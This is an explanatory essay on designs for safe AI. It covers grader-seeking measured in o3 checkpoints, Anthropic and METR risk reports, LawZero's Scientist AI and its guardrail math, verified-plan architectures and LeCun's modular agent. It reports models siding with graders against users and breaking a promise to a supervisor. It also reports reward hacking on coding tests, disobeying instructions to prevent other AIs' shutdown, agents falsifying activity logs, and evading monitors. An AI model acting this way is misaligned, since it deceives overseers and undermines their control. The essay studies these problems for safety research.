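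Anthropic has trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from a model's internal activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5. The model represented training tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from those that were not, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is good evidence for the "inspect afterwards" half of the view, because researchers found a representation of the grader although nobody had built a part for it, and they checked their reading by changing it.

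In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a very low but not negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument with eight main claims. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment in all situations, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and how Anthropic trained and tested these models. None of the eight claims is about how a model's world model, planner and objective fit together.

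Outsiders can check some of this work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the independent evaluator METR received access from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to their best internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer or act.

### A model that sides with its grader

All these methods face the same difficulty. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader will behave exactly like one that tries to do what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents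 reversed the preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then measured

> gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader wants it and users do not) − (how often it uses that style when users want it and the grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The experiment turned out to need a conflict between the two preferences. In an earlier version, the documents described only one party's wishes. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that shifted towards the grader's taste might have been trying to serve users and using the grader as a guide to what they liked.

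The team applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties. The trend towards siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

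The team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap rose from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's rate before it had read any documents was already close to 87%, so the documents mainly changed its behavior when they led it to believe that the grader valued honesty.

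This is limited evidence, because it comes from one training run of an older model, most of the tasks were short, and adding beliefs may have changed the model in other ways. But the researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right loyalty in most tests, though it often failed with the model trained to please users. Redwood Research had trained another model in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one measure, that model had a gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, against 33 for the original.

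The result is awkward for the view that safety should begin with rewards, because a reward can be correct every time and still reinforce the wrong goal. It also shows that a goal depends on the rest of the system, since a model can aim to please its grader only if its world model includes a grader. As models learn more about the world and their own place in it, training can reinforce a wider range of goals.

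### What keeps current models safe

Anthropic's August report rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing.

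The agreement is reassuring about the models in the report, but gives little reassurance about the method that produced them. By the standard Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2016, safety that depends on what a system cannot yet do is not a long-term solution. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

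The limits may not last long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025) that he considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

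### Whether architecture is the remedy

Someone who puts training first can accept all this evidence and still deny that a designed architecture would help. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they show the effects of capability training alone. That training also rewarded results, which is not what Dewey had recommended. If rewarding results teaches models to please graders, developers could reward sound reasoning instead, or fix the graders.

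A designed architecture could have the same fault. If engineers gave a system a separate, readable objective that scored whatever the grader reported, a good planner would pursue the grader's approval from the start. The engineers could at least see the mistake in the code, but correcting it would require solving ontology identification for "what the developers intend", a much vaguer concept than "diamond".

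The view's defenders can also point out that researchers found the problem by examining trained models. Højmark and colleagues did not need a map of o3's parts, and they suggest that developers could use the same measurement during training as an early warning. Developers can also respond to warnings. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents.

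This reply is right that bad training does not prove the case for architecture, but its proposed fix is less convincing. The usual way to stop a model from learning the wrong goal is to train it in more varied situations, so that pursuing the wrong goal gets less reward. This may fail if the model correctly predicts what each grader wants, because such a model will get as much reward as an aligned one in every situation the developers add. Training against its bad behaviour may only teach it more about the grader. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis with some preliminary evidence.

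Better training would also need a trustworthy way to measure success. Cotra observes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. The method of invented documents has a similar weakness, because a more capable model might notice that its beliefs were planted and suppress any behaviour that would give it away. Behaviour in the test therefore could not establish whether a small gap meant that training had worked or that the model had recognised the test.

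## The view that the core should predict and have no goals

The o3 versions that learned to side with their grader had been trained with rewards for what their outputs achieved. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, thinks developers should never train the most capable part of a system in this way. He would train it only to predict, and put any goals in ordinary program code that people can read. LawZero, his nonprofit in Montreal, is developing such a system, called Scientist AI.

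Bengio thinks better graders would not be enough, because unwanted goals also enter earlier in training. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* points out that models first learn to imitate text by people pursuing their own goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards the approval of human raters, whom a model can flatter or deceive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of models that disobeyed instructions in order to stop people from shutting down other AI systems. He found this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, but it could come from imitation, since people protect others like themselves.

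### Where the parts go

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that a system's agency depends on its intelligence, the actions available to it and how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others. They want a highly intelligent core with few available actions and no preferences among outcomes.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail. The design's core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. In the formula for the warehouse robot, the Predictor would be the world model M, without the objective U or the planner.

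A second learned component, the Explainer, generates statements that may be relevant to the answer. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely the statements are to be true, and the system averages its answer over several sets of statements. Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the generator and the Predictor the estimator. They accept that the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because only the estimator, which evaluates them, has to be neutral.

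Everything else belongs to the scaffold, the program code that sends questions to the Predictor and determines what to do with the answers. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. It queries the Predictor on how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, then compares the answers with limits that people have set.

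People can read the scaffold, its limits and the statements that pass through the system, but not the Predictor's weights. Even when an answer comes with an explanation, the probability of each statement in it comes from those same weights. An inspector could at least test the explanation by adding to the context that one of its statements is false and seeing whether the answer changes. Fornasiere and colleagues say that predictions "must flow through an interpretable structure", but the later design also lets the Predictor answer directly, without the Explainer, which leaves no explanation to test.

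### From a sentence to a probability

An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "Our product is safe" learns to write similar sentences. LawZero wants the Predictor to learn from the sentence without repeating it or treating it as true. LawZero therefore rewrites the data before training, a step it calls contextualisation.

If the sentence comes from a company's press release, as in an example by Lu and Bengio, the rewritten record reads "Company X stated on this date that its product is safe", which is true whether or not the product is safe. LawZero calls such a record a communication act. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go into the data in a different form that marks them as facts.

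During training, the Predictor has to account for the company's statement. The Explainer must offer "Company X's product is safe" as one possible explanation, written in the form reserved for facts and hypotheses. The training data doesn't label this hypothesis as true or false, so the Predictor has to give it a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the hypothesis helps explain the rest of the data.

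Some invented numbers show the effect. Say that the product has an even chance of being safe, and that the company would call it safe 99% of the time if it were and 95% of the time if it were not. After the press release, the probability that the product is safe is

> (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The company's press release is almost no evidence that its product is safe. If an independent laboratory that passes 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones then passes this one, the probability that it is safe rises to about 0.90. A thousand copies of the press release should make little difference, provided the Predictor recognises them as copies. Bengio and colleagues also expect the Predictor to learn that the Flat Earth Society says the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but to give the claim itself a negligible probability because it conflicts with nearly everything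 else in the data.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the method would not work without some verified facts. These facts mainly teach the Predictor to distinguish describing the world from reporting what people say. Psychology and politics have few verified facts, so the Predictor must carry this distinction over from mathematics, computer code and science. If it fails to, he expects it to give cautious probabilities, far from 0 and 1.

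A worse possible failure is that the Predictor learns to treat "X is true" as meaning something like "well-informed people accept X". The two agree so often that the data might contain little evidence to tell them apart. Bengio and colleagues argue that the real meaning would explain measurements, contradictions and translations more simply, but they present this as an assumption for developers to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives paraphrases of a claim the same probability.

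They also specify what contextualisation must achieve without giving an algorithm for it, and some sentences will be hard to sort. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although it is a conclusion from many studies rather than a single measurement. Bengio doubts that a small percentage of errors would matter much. That is plausible for scattered errors, but a consistent bias in what counts as a fact could affect answers on many subjects.

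### Training without a stake in the outcome

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign after starting from a given set of initial beliefs and taking all the data into account:

> P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is the context and D_n is the fixed set of n training records. P_0 is the initial beliefs, or prior, which might favour causal explanations with short descriptions. Training minimises a loss that is zero only if the Predictor gives exactly these probabilities. Nobody can compute them exactly for such a wide range of questions, so a real Predictor would only approximate them.

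Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if the prior, the data and the kind of model determine its answers, regardless of the effects of giving them. This definition differs from the everyday idea of honesty as saying what one believes, and a Predictor that meets it can still be wrong. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses an earlier worry that training an AI to state only its beliefs might encourage it to hold convenient beliefs. The paper attributes that worry to too simple a definition of honesty, but finds that honesty training still raises problems of applicability, alignment and safety.

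Even with a suitable target, training might also reward something else. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can make his prediction come true by forecasting a defeat and playing badly. To remove that incentive, LawZero requires training to be consequence-invariant, meaning the effects of releasing a prediction never count for or against the Predictor, though it can still learn to forecast those effects.

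The rule also covers the choice between versions of the Predictor. Developers may not choose a version because its answers turned out well after release. They may include what happened after release in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break the rule, and commercial developers might find it hard to avoid doing this.

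Bengio and colleagues also state the rule as a mathematical symmetry. Roughly, swapping two futures that are equally likely given the past should not change how training proceeds. To show what this would mean for a Predictor, they use the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast influences the direction, and any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes accurate once published, so a Predictor could use its forecasts to steer the number.

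To steer the number to 5 from anywhere, the Predictor would have to push it up from both 3 and −3. But a Predictor that treats up and down as mirror images must push down from 3 if it pushes up from −3. So it can't steer the number to 5, though it can still steer it to 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out some hidden goals but permits others. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how much protection it would give in more realistic cases. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because an imperfect Predictor would break it by accident. They also say the symmetry would be hard to test from a system's behaviour.

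### How the guardrail decides

Nothing in a Predictor with no goals prevents it from helping a poisoner. In LawZero's example, a user enters the claim that following certain steps would yield 5 grams or more of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing this figure, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate how likely serious harm is if the user sees the figure and how likely it is if the user gets no answer. The first probability is 30%, so the scaffold withholds the figure and returns "noprediction".

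The exact rule compares the two answers:

> added risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. A scaffold that let the odds no more than double would block the release. Designers can describe the harm in ordinary language, whereas formal verification would need a mathematical definition. If the description has several meanings, an honest Predictor should take each into account, which would tend to make the guardrail more cautious.

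The rule assumes that giving no answer is safe. That may be true of a question about toxins, but a robot waiting for an answer in the middle of an aisle could be in the way. Small risks can also compound. If each of 100 permitted answers raised the odds of harm by 5% over their previous level, the odds would end up about 130 times as high. Bengio and colleagues say that developers would have to check separately that the risk from the whole series of answers stayed within an acceptable limit.

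### The 2026 safety bound

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm would disable it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing the guardrail, would together raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove that at every step of training

> chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

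R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained Predictors are grouped by their loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training had produced a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The bound is useful only if R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm often takes many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. Its guardrail would have to miss the danger at all 10,000 moments. If each miss had a 1% probability and was independent of the others, the chance of missing every one would be 10^−20,000.

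They don't claim that the misses would be independent, and misses in a neural network probably wouldn't be. One false belief, such as that gradual encouragement never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000. If one untrained Predictor in a million had that belief, R would be at least about one in a million, however many errors the harm required. The argument is also much weaker for harm that a single wrong answer can cause, since no errors have to be coordinated.

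An appendix to the paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats all of a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a million questions, 10,000 of them critical to safety, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, 1% of its squared length will come from the critical questions, and the chance that at least half of it does is below 10^−350,000. But according to the paper, the advantage could disappear if a network's easiest errors were the dangerous ones. A shared false belief would be an error of this kind.

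Bengio put the idea more simply to 80,000 Hours: "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" A typical untrained network can do very little, so there is little reason to fear one. But the bound also depends on dangerous Predictors being rare among the untrained networks that, by an extraordinary coincidence, predict as well as trained ones. There is much less reason to be confident of this, because nobody could draw enough random networks to find even one that predicts so well.

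The argument that C is small depends on consequence invariance. If training never rewards the effects of predictions, it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by accident, if whatever made them dangerous also made them easier to learn. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether the information that steers training could also identify dangerous Predictors. They accept that neither R nor C can be calculated in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not establish it.

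The safety case also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched its target perfectly. Otherwise, training could succeed completely and still produce a dangerous Predictor. If this assumption holds and the Predictor approaches its target, the system becomes safe in the limit, whatever the values of R and C. But we can't tell from this how much training is enough.

Even then, "safe" means safe according to the ideal posterior, which reflects only what is in the data. If the data contained nothing about how heavy loads affect the warehouse robot's brakes, an honest Predictor might underestimate the risk of a collision and let the robot take the fast route. Bengio and colleagues exclude such mistakes from their result, which covers only hidden goals in the Predictor.

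### Predictions that change the outcome

Forecasts can influence events even if the forecaster wants nothing. Suppose a bank run has a 90% chance of happening if the published forecast is above 50%, because customers rush to withdraw their money, and a 5% chance otherwise. Either forecast, 90% or 5%, would be correct once published, so whoever chose between them would largely decide whether the bank survived.

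LawZero responds by taking that choice away from the Predictor. In training, the Predictor answers only conditional questions, such as how likely a run would be if the published forecast were 5%. The scaffold then looks for forecasts that would remain correct after publication and chooses between them by a written rule. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the least committal forecast. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to choose the safer forecast.

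This is an improvement because people can read the rule and argue about it. But it works only if the Predictor answers the conditional questions well, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Sometimes no forecast is correct. If workers avoided any aisle that the warehouse's screens described as probably crowded, and filled any described as probably empty, every forecast would be wrong. The scaffold would have to publish the least inaccurate one.

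### Agents inside the Predictor

To predict people, the Predictor has to represent liars and their plans. LawZero replies that modelling a liar is different from lying, just as a climate model can predict a storm without having the goal of causing one. If the evidence suggested that a hidden schemer was active, an honest Predictor would predict more harm, and the guardrail would block more actions.

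A learned optimiser with its own aim somewhere in the Predictor's weights is harder to rule out. Bengio and colleagues reply that its aim would either show up in the Explainer's statements, where people could find it, or produce the coordinated errors that their bound covers. The second part of this reply adds no protection if R or C is large. They also concede that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, so they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.

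In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the system may withhold knowledge but argues that it will not lie. If withheld knowledge showed up as uncertainty, the guardrail could block the action, making the system less useful but no less safe. But the guardrail would not block a harmful action if the system confidently underestimated the harm.

### Agency in the scaffold

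A few lines of code could turn the Predictor into an agent. The code would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve a goal, then carry out the one with the highest probability. 80,000 Hours interviewer Rob Wiblin raised this with Bengio, who agreed and now wants to build agents in much this way. The goal would at least be visible in the code. But the code would choose plans the way the warehouse robot's planner does, so if it compared 1,000 plans, it would tend to pick one whose chances the Predictor had overestimated, even if the Predictor were honest.

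In response, Bengio proposes using one network both to propose actions and to judge their harm, and training it not to strongly favor actions whose harm it can't estimate reliably. He says that the mathematics of the Predictor extends to such an agent, but the published result does not cover this case. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agentic scaffolds, and of several Predictors working together, to future work.

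LawZero's first product would be in a more difficult position, because it is meant to be a guardrail that attaches to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero would not control how other companies train those models, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail facing a completely adversarial agent is "hopeless", because the agent will always find a way around it. Current agents may not be that hostile, but some try to mislead monitors. Lu and Bengio describe OpenAI agents that found ways to make an activity log show one command when they had run another. The two recommend the Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside limits on what an agent can access and independent checks on what it does.

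### Competing with existing models

A safe design does little good if nobody uses it, and critics doubt that a system that never learns by pursuing goals could match the leading models, or that LawZero could build one in time. Bengio replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that the Predictor could use the same kinds of network and much the same data as existing models, with a different training objective. It could also learn from records of what other agents did, and a scaffold could use it to choose informative experiments. He expects it to be more capable than existing models because it would have to reason about causes.

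Wiblin doubted this, since the companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it made models more capable. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to what already works. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, so his first reason no longer applies. Competition could have the effect he describes whether or not the design is good.

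Bengio said a guardrail would need less computing power than the agent it monitors because its job is more specialised. He also warned that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself, so it is unclear how large the guardrail would have to be. If it has to be as intelligent as the agent, it could roughly double the computing power needed.

By the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing parts of the system. Bengio plans to train small models (fewer than about 10 billion weights) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. LawZero would also retrain larger existing models with the new objective. Retraining is cheaper, but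 the safety bound would not apply because those models would already have learned to imitate people.

LawZero does not appear to have published a trained Predictor or any test results for one. Bengio said that in early experiments with publicly available models, even a little further training on anything lowered their benchmark scores. He suspects that their developers had trained them to do well on those benchmarks. Another explanation is that the extra training may have made the models less capable, and LawZero will have to tell the two apart before it can show that honesty does not reduce capability.

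## The view that world model, planner and safety rules should be separate modules

LawZero would keep goals out of its Predictor, but people could not read the Predictor's weights. Other researchers want to separate the system more firmly into one part that predicts and another that plans, with safety rules written by people to limit the plans. They disagree about which part most needs to be readable. David "davidad" Dalrymple wants a readable world model. Yann LeCun would train the world model as a neural network and write the basic objective by hand. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues write the decision-making part as explicit rules, so that software can check every choice that part could make.

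### Plans that come with a proof

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad proposed separating learning about the world from planning, and planning from acting. He cited MuZero, which keeps its learned model of a game separate from its search, but he wanted people to understand his world model as well as they understand existing science. He has since marked this draft as largely outdated.

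*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs that combine a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects of the AI's actions are acceptable. The verifier tries to prove that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

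A system must be able to satisfy a specification completely, after which it gains nothing by doing more. This differs from the objective U in the warehouse robot's formula, which can always reward a little more speed. The planner can be an unreadable network because the verifier checks its plans.

The verifier can be simple even when the proofs are long. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but checking one takes only a few hundred lines of code that people can read, so developers don't have to trust the AI that finds the proof. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with ARIA, the British research agency that funds work on this approach, Davidad pointed out that a program can pass its tests by cheating but has to be correct in every case to pass a proof checker. This is an advantage over the graders that o3 learned to get high scores from, provided that people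 have specified the right thing to prove.

### Checking a robot's rules

Suppose the robot has to cross an aisle where one worker comes and goes. It can see whether the worker is in the aisle, and it can switch on a red light at the entrance. The robot and the worker must never be in the aisle together. The world model has eight states, because the robot and the worker can each be inside or outside and the light can be on or off. In each step the robot and the worker act at the same time. The worker may stay, leave or enter, but never enters if the light was on when the step began.

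Engineers first try the rule "drive in if the aisle is empty". A checking program starts with the robot and the worker outside the aisle and the light off, then tries everything the worker might do. In the first step, the robot sees an empty aisle and drives in, and the worker walks in at the same moment. The program reports this sequence, so the engineers can see how the rule fails.

They change the rules so that the robot switches on the light, waits until the aisle is empty, drives through and switches off the light as it leaves:

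| State | Robot | Worker | Light | Robot's action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | outside | outside | off | switches on the light | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | outside | outside | on | drives in | 4 |
| 3 | outside | inside | on | waits | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | inside | outside | on | drives out, switches off the light | 1 |

Starting from state 1, the program finds only these four states and six possible steps between them. None of the four is forbidden, and every step leads to one of them, so the result holds for any number of trips. This result does not show that the robot will deliver anything. A robot that never moved would pass the same check, and this robot waits in state 3 forever if the worker never leaves.

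The proof also depends on the world model being right that workers never walk past a red light. It assumes that the sensor never misses the worker, that the bulb works and that the aisle has no second entrance. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, then

> chance of staying safe ≥ (1 − ε)^n

A hundred trips without waiting take 300 steps. If the model is wrong at most once in 1,000 steps, the guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is 0.999^300, or about 74%. Guaranteeing 99% would require an error rate below about one in 30,000. The true chance may be much higher, since most errors would not put anyone in danger, but the formula treats every error as dangerous.

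The proof cannot supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it, perhaps by watching how often workers ignore the light. Its value may also change. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. Similarly, workers who learn that the robot is careful might start to walk past its light.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues avoid some of these assumptions by proving something narrower. They study belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that keep explicit records of their beliefs, goals and adopted plans. The robot might record a belief that the aisle is empty, a goal of delivering a box and a plan to drive in. The researchers have used exhaustive checking on the decision-making programs of unmanned aircraft and of vehicles that drive in convoy.

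The check does not require an accurate model of the worker, because the checker can let the sensors report anything, in any order, and examine what the agent decides. Outside the aisle, the robot can have four combinations of beliefs about the worker and the light, and it drives in under only one of them. This proves that it never chooses to enter an aisle where it believes there is a worker. The result holds even if workers ignore the light, but the robot could still hit someone it failed to detect. After such an accident, investigators could at least exclude the decision rules as the cause and look at the sensors.

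Exhaustive checking quickly gets harder because each extra yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations. Twenty beliefs give about a million combinations, and 50 give about a thousand trillion. Checking programs can avoid examining each combination separately, but they still need explicit rules to start from, and an agent whose decisions come from a language model has none.

### Where the world model comes from

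Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A system at level 0 has no world model. At level 1, it has a trained simulator that nobody can read, which is probably the closest match for LawZero's Predictor. At level 3, human experts have fully audited its causal models, and at level 4, somebody has proved that its models are sound simplifications of physics. At level 5, it needs no world model because its specification covers every possible world.

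Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but they could hardly do so for a whole economy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as program code for people to audit. Human behaviour may be too complex for a model that is both readable and accurate. If so, the model can list everything a person might do, and the verifier can accept a plan only if it is safe in every case. The checking program treated the worker this way.

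*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write such world models. The researchers gave five models descriptions of nine simple games and asked for the players, states, actions and probabilities in a structured form. Of 135 attempts, 134 produced an internally consistent world model, but only 28 of those matched the researchers' version exactly. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids the instructions had ruled out and produced a world model with 101 states.

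The number of exact matches was low partly because the test penalises a world model for being more detailed than the reference. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, matched the reference in 9 of its 27 attempts, while Claude Opus 5 matched it once, although all 27 of its world models were consistent. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning. They did not test whether the differences from the reference would make a planner act badly.

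Their results on more open-ended situations are more worrying for safety, because four of the five language models mostly left out things the researchers expected to see. Leaving a possible accident out of a world model may make the verifier approve a bad plan, whereas including too many may make it reject a good one. If the aisle model lacked state 3, in which a worker walks in just as the light comes on, the verifier would approve a plan in which the robot switches on the light and then drives in without looking.

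Davidad argued that if any of the main hypotheses behind his architecture were false, people would find out before deployment. The missing state is a counterexample, at least on a small scale, because the proof succeeds without revealing the omission. Human auditors might notice it in a model with eight states, but this would be much harder in a model with millions.

Small changes in wording also altered the world models. Naming the country in 14 situations that involved local customs lowered agreement with the reference structure for four of the five language models, by up to 0.144 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores on an automatic checklist of what each world model should contain moved by at most 0.019, so the checklist would not have revealed that the verifier had been given a different problem.

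### Guards with simpler models

A self-driving car uses neural networks to build its model of the road while it drives, so nobody can audit that model in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that assurance, the work of justifying confidence in a system, should therefore centre on the model of the world. Engineers can add a guard, built to a very high standard, that simulates each proposed action and blocks unsafe ones. But a guard that uses the car's model will miss any pedestrian the model has missed.

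Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the guard its own sensor and a much simpler model. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs little more than a radar and some equations of motion, and engineers can justify strong confidence in it under narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But the system is crude. It might detect an obstruction and brake hard for a cardboard box that the main system correctly recognises as safe to drive over, perhaps causing a collision from behind.

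They would put another learned system between the two, with a different model from the main one. It might not recognise the box either, but it could change lanes early as a precaution. This middle layer would come with no guarantee of safety. It would only have to make emergency stops less frequent, which is much easier to show than safety.

In the warehouse, a laser scanner could stop the robot whenever anything came within two metres. This would protect a worker who ignored the red light, and the engineers would not have to predict how often that happens. But even a very simple guard like this relies on some kind of self-model. Two metres is enough only if the brakes work as well as the engineers assumed, and they might not when the robot is carrying a heavy load.

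In the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby hope for perception that works in the opposite direction, with the car using its world model to predict what its cameras should show and correcting the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error would trigger a slower, more careful process. That could help with context-robustness by warning the car that its model no longer fits the road. This check would not catch every error, since a model can predict images well and still be wrong about something important, as happened with one of Chen and Tan's two robot arms.

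### LeCun's modular agent

LeCun also puts the world model at the centre, but he wants the system to learn it from data such as video. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* summarises the design he published in 2022, when he was at Meta. The world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores those results, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. This is the warehouse robot's formula with the sign of U reversed.

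In LeCun's design, engineers write the basic costs by hand, and training cannot change them. These costs work like built-in drives such as hunger or pain. Another module, the configurator, adjusts the rest of the system to the task, including how much weight each cost gets. People would have to use the configurator to change what the agent is trying to do, but LeCun described it in little detail. He also wanted the costs to include safety guardrails, but he did not specify what they would be.

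The design could make plans easier to check. Before the agent acted, software could reject any plan that the agent's world model predicted would lead to a catastrophe. However, LeCun's world model predicts abstract features and leaves out most visual detail. This reduces the computation needed for planning, but a safety check would require knowing which features mean that a person is in the aisle. The summary expresses optimism that interpretability research could identify them, but some commenters did not share that optimism.

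The modules' roles might also overlap. According to the summary, the world model or the configurator could learn to do some of the planning, especially if developers train the modules together. The warehouse robot's collision risk and penalty became mixed together in the same way. Even if developers trained the world model separately on prediction, the configurator would still have to learn to work with the other modules.

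*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) says that LeCun has left Meta and started a company, AMI, to build world models that understand the physical world, with a reported $1 billion in seed funding. In July 2026 he said that large language models were useful but would not lead to real intelligence. His argument is mainly about what AI will be able to do. If he is right, future systems may have a separate world model for reasons unrelated to safety, which would remove one practical objection to modular design. But a better world model would also make the planner more effective at pursuing whatever objectives the engineers had written, including badly chosen ones.

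### When every module works as designed

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that designs like these can leave the main problem unsolved. Even if the world model predicts correctly, the planner plans well and the objective scores outcomes exactly as its designers specified, the system may carry out a plan to wipe out humanity. This can happen if the objective gives a high score to something that it should have scored low.

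This can happen on a small scale in the aisle. Suppose the robot's objective rewards fast deliveries. If the robot leaves the red light on permanently, each trip takes two steps instead of three, and the checking program still finds no forbidden state, but workers can never enter the aisle to restock the shelves. With only a light switch, the robot can't do much harm, but a system that could run companies or design viruses would have far more ways to satisfy a rule at people's expense.

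Byrnes also doubts that knowing the format of each module would help much. People can already read the code that trains and runs a network, but not what the network has learned, and a large world model in some other format could be just as hard to follow. Five million lines of code with a million meaningless variable names would be only slightly better than a network. He also doesn't think engineers could make a planner safe by limiting how far ahead it searches, because nobody knows how long a dangerous plan has to be, and it might be shorter than the plan people wanted.

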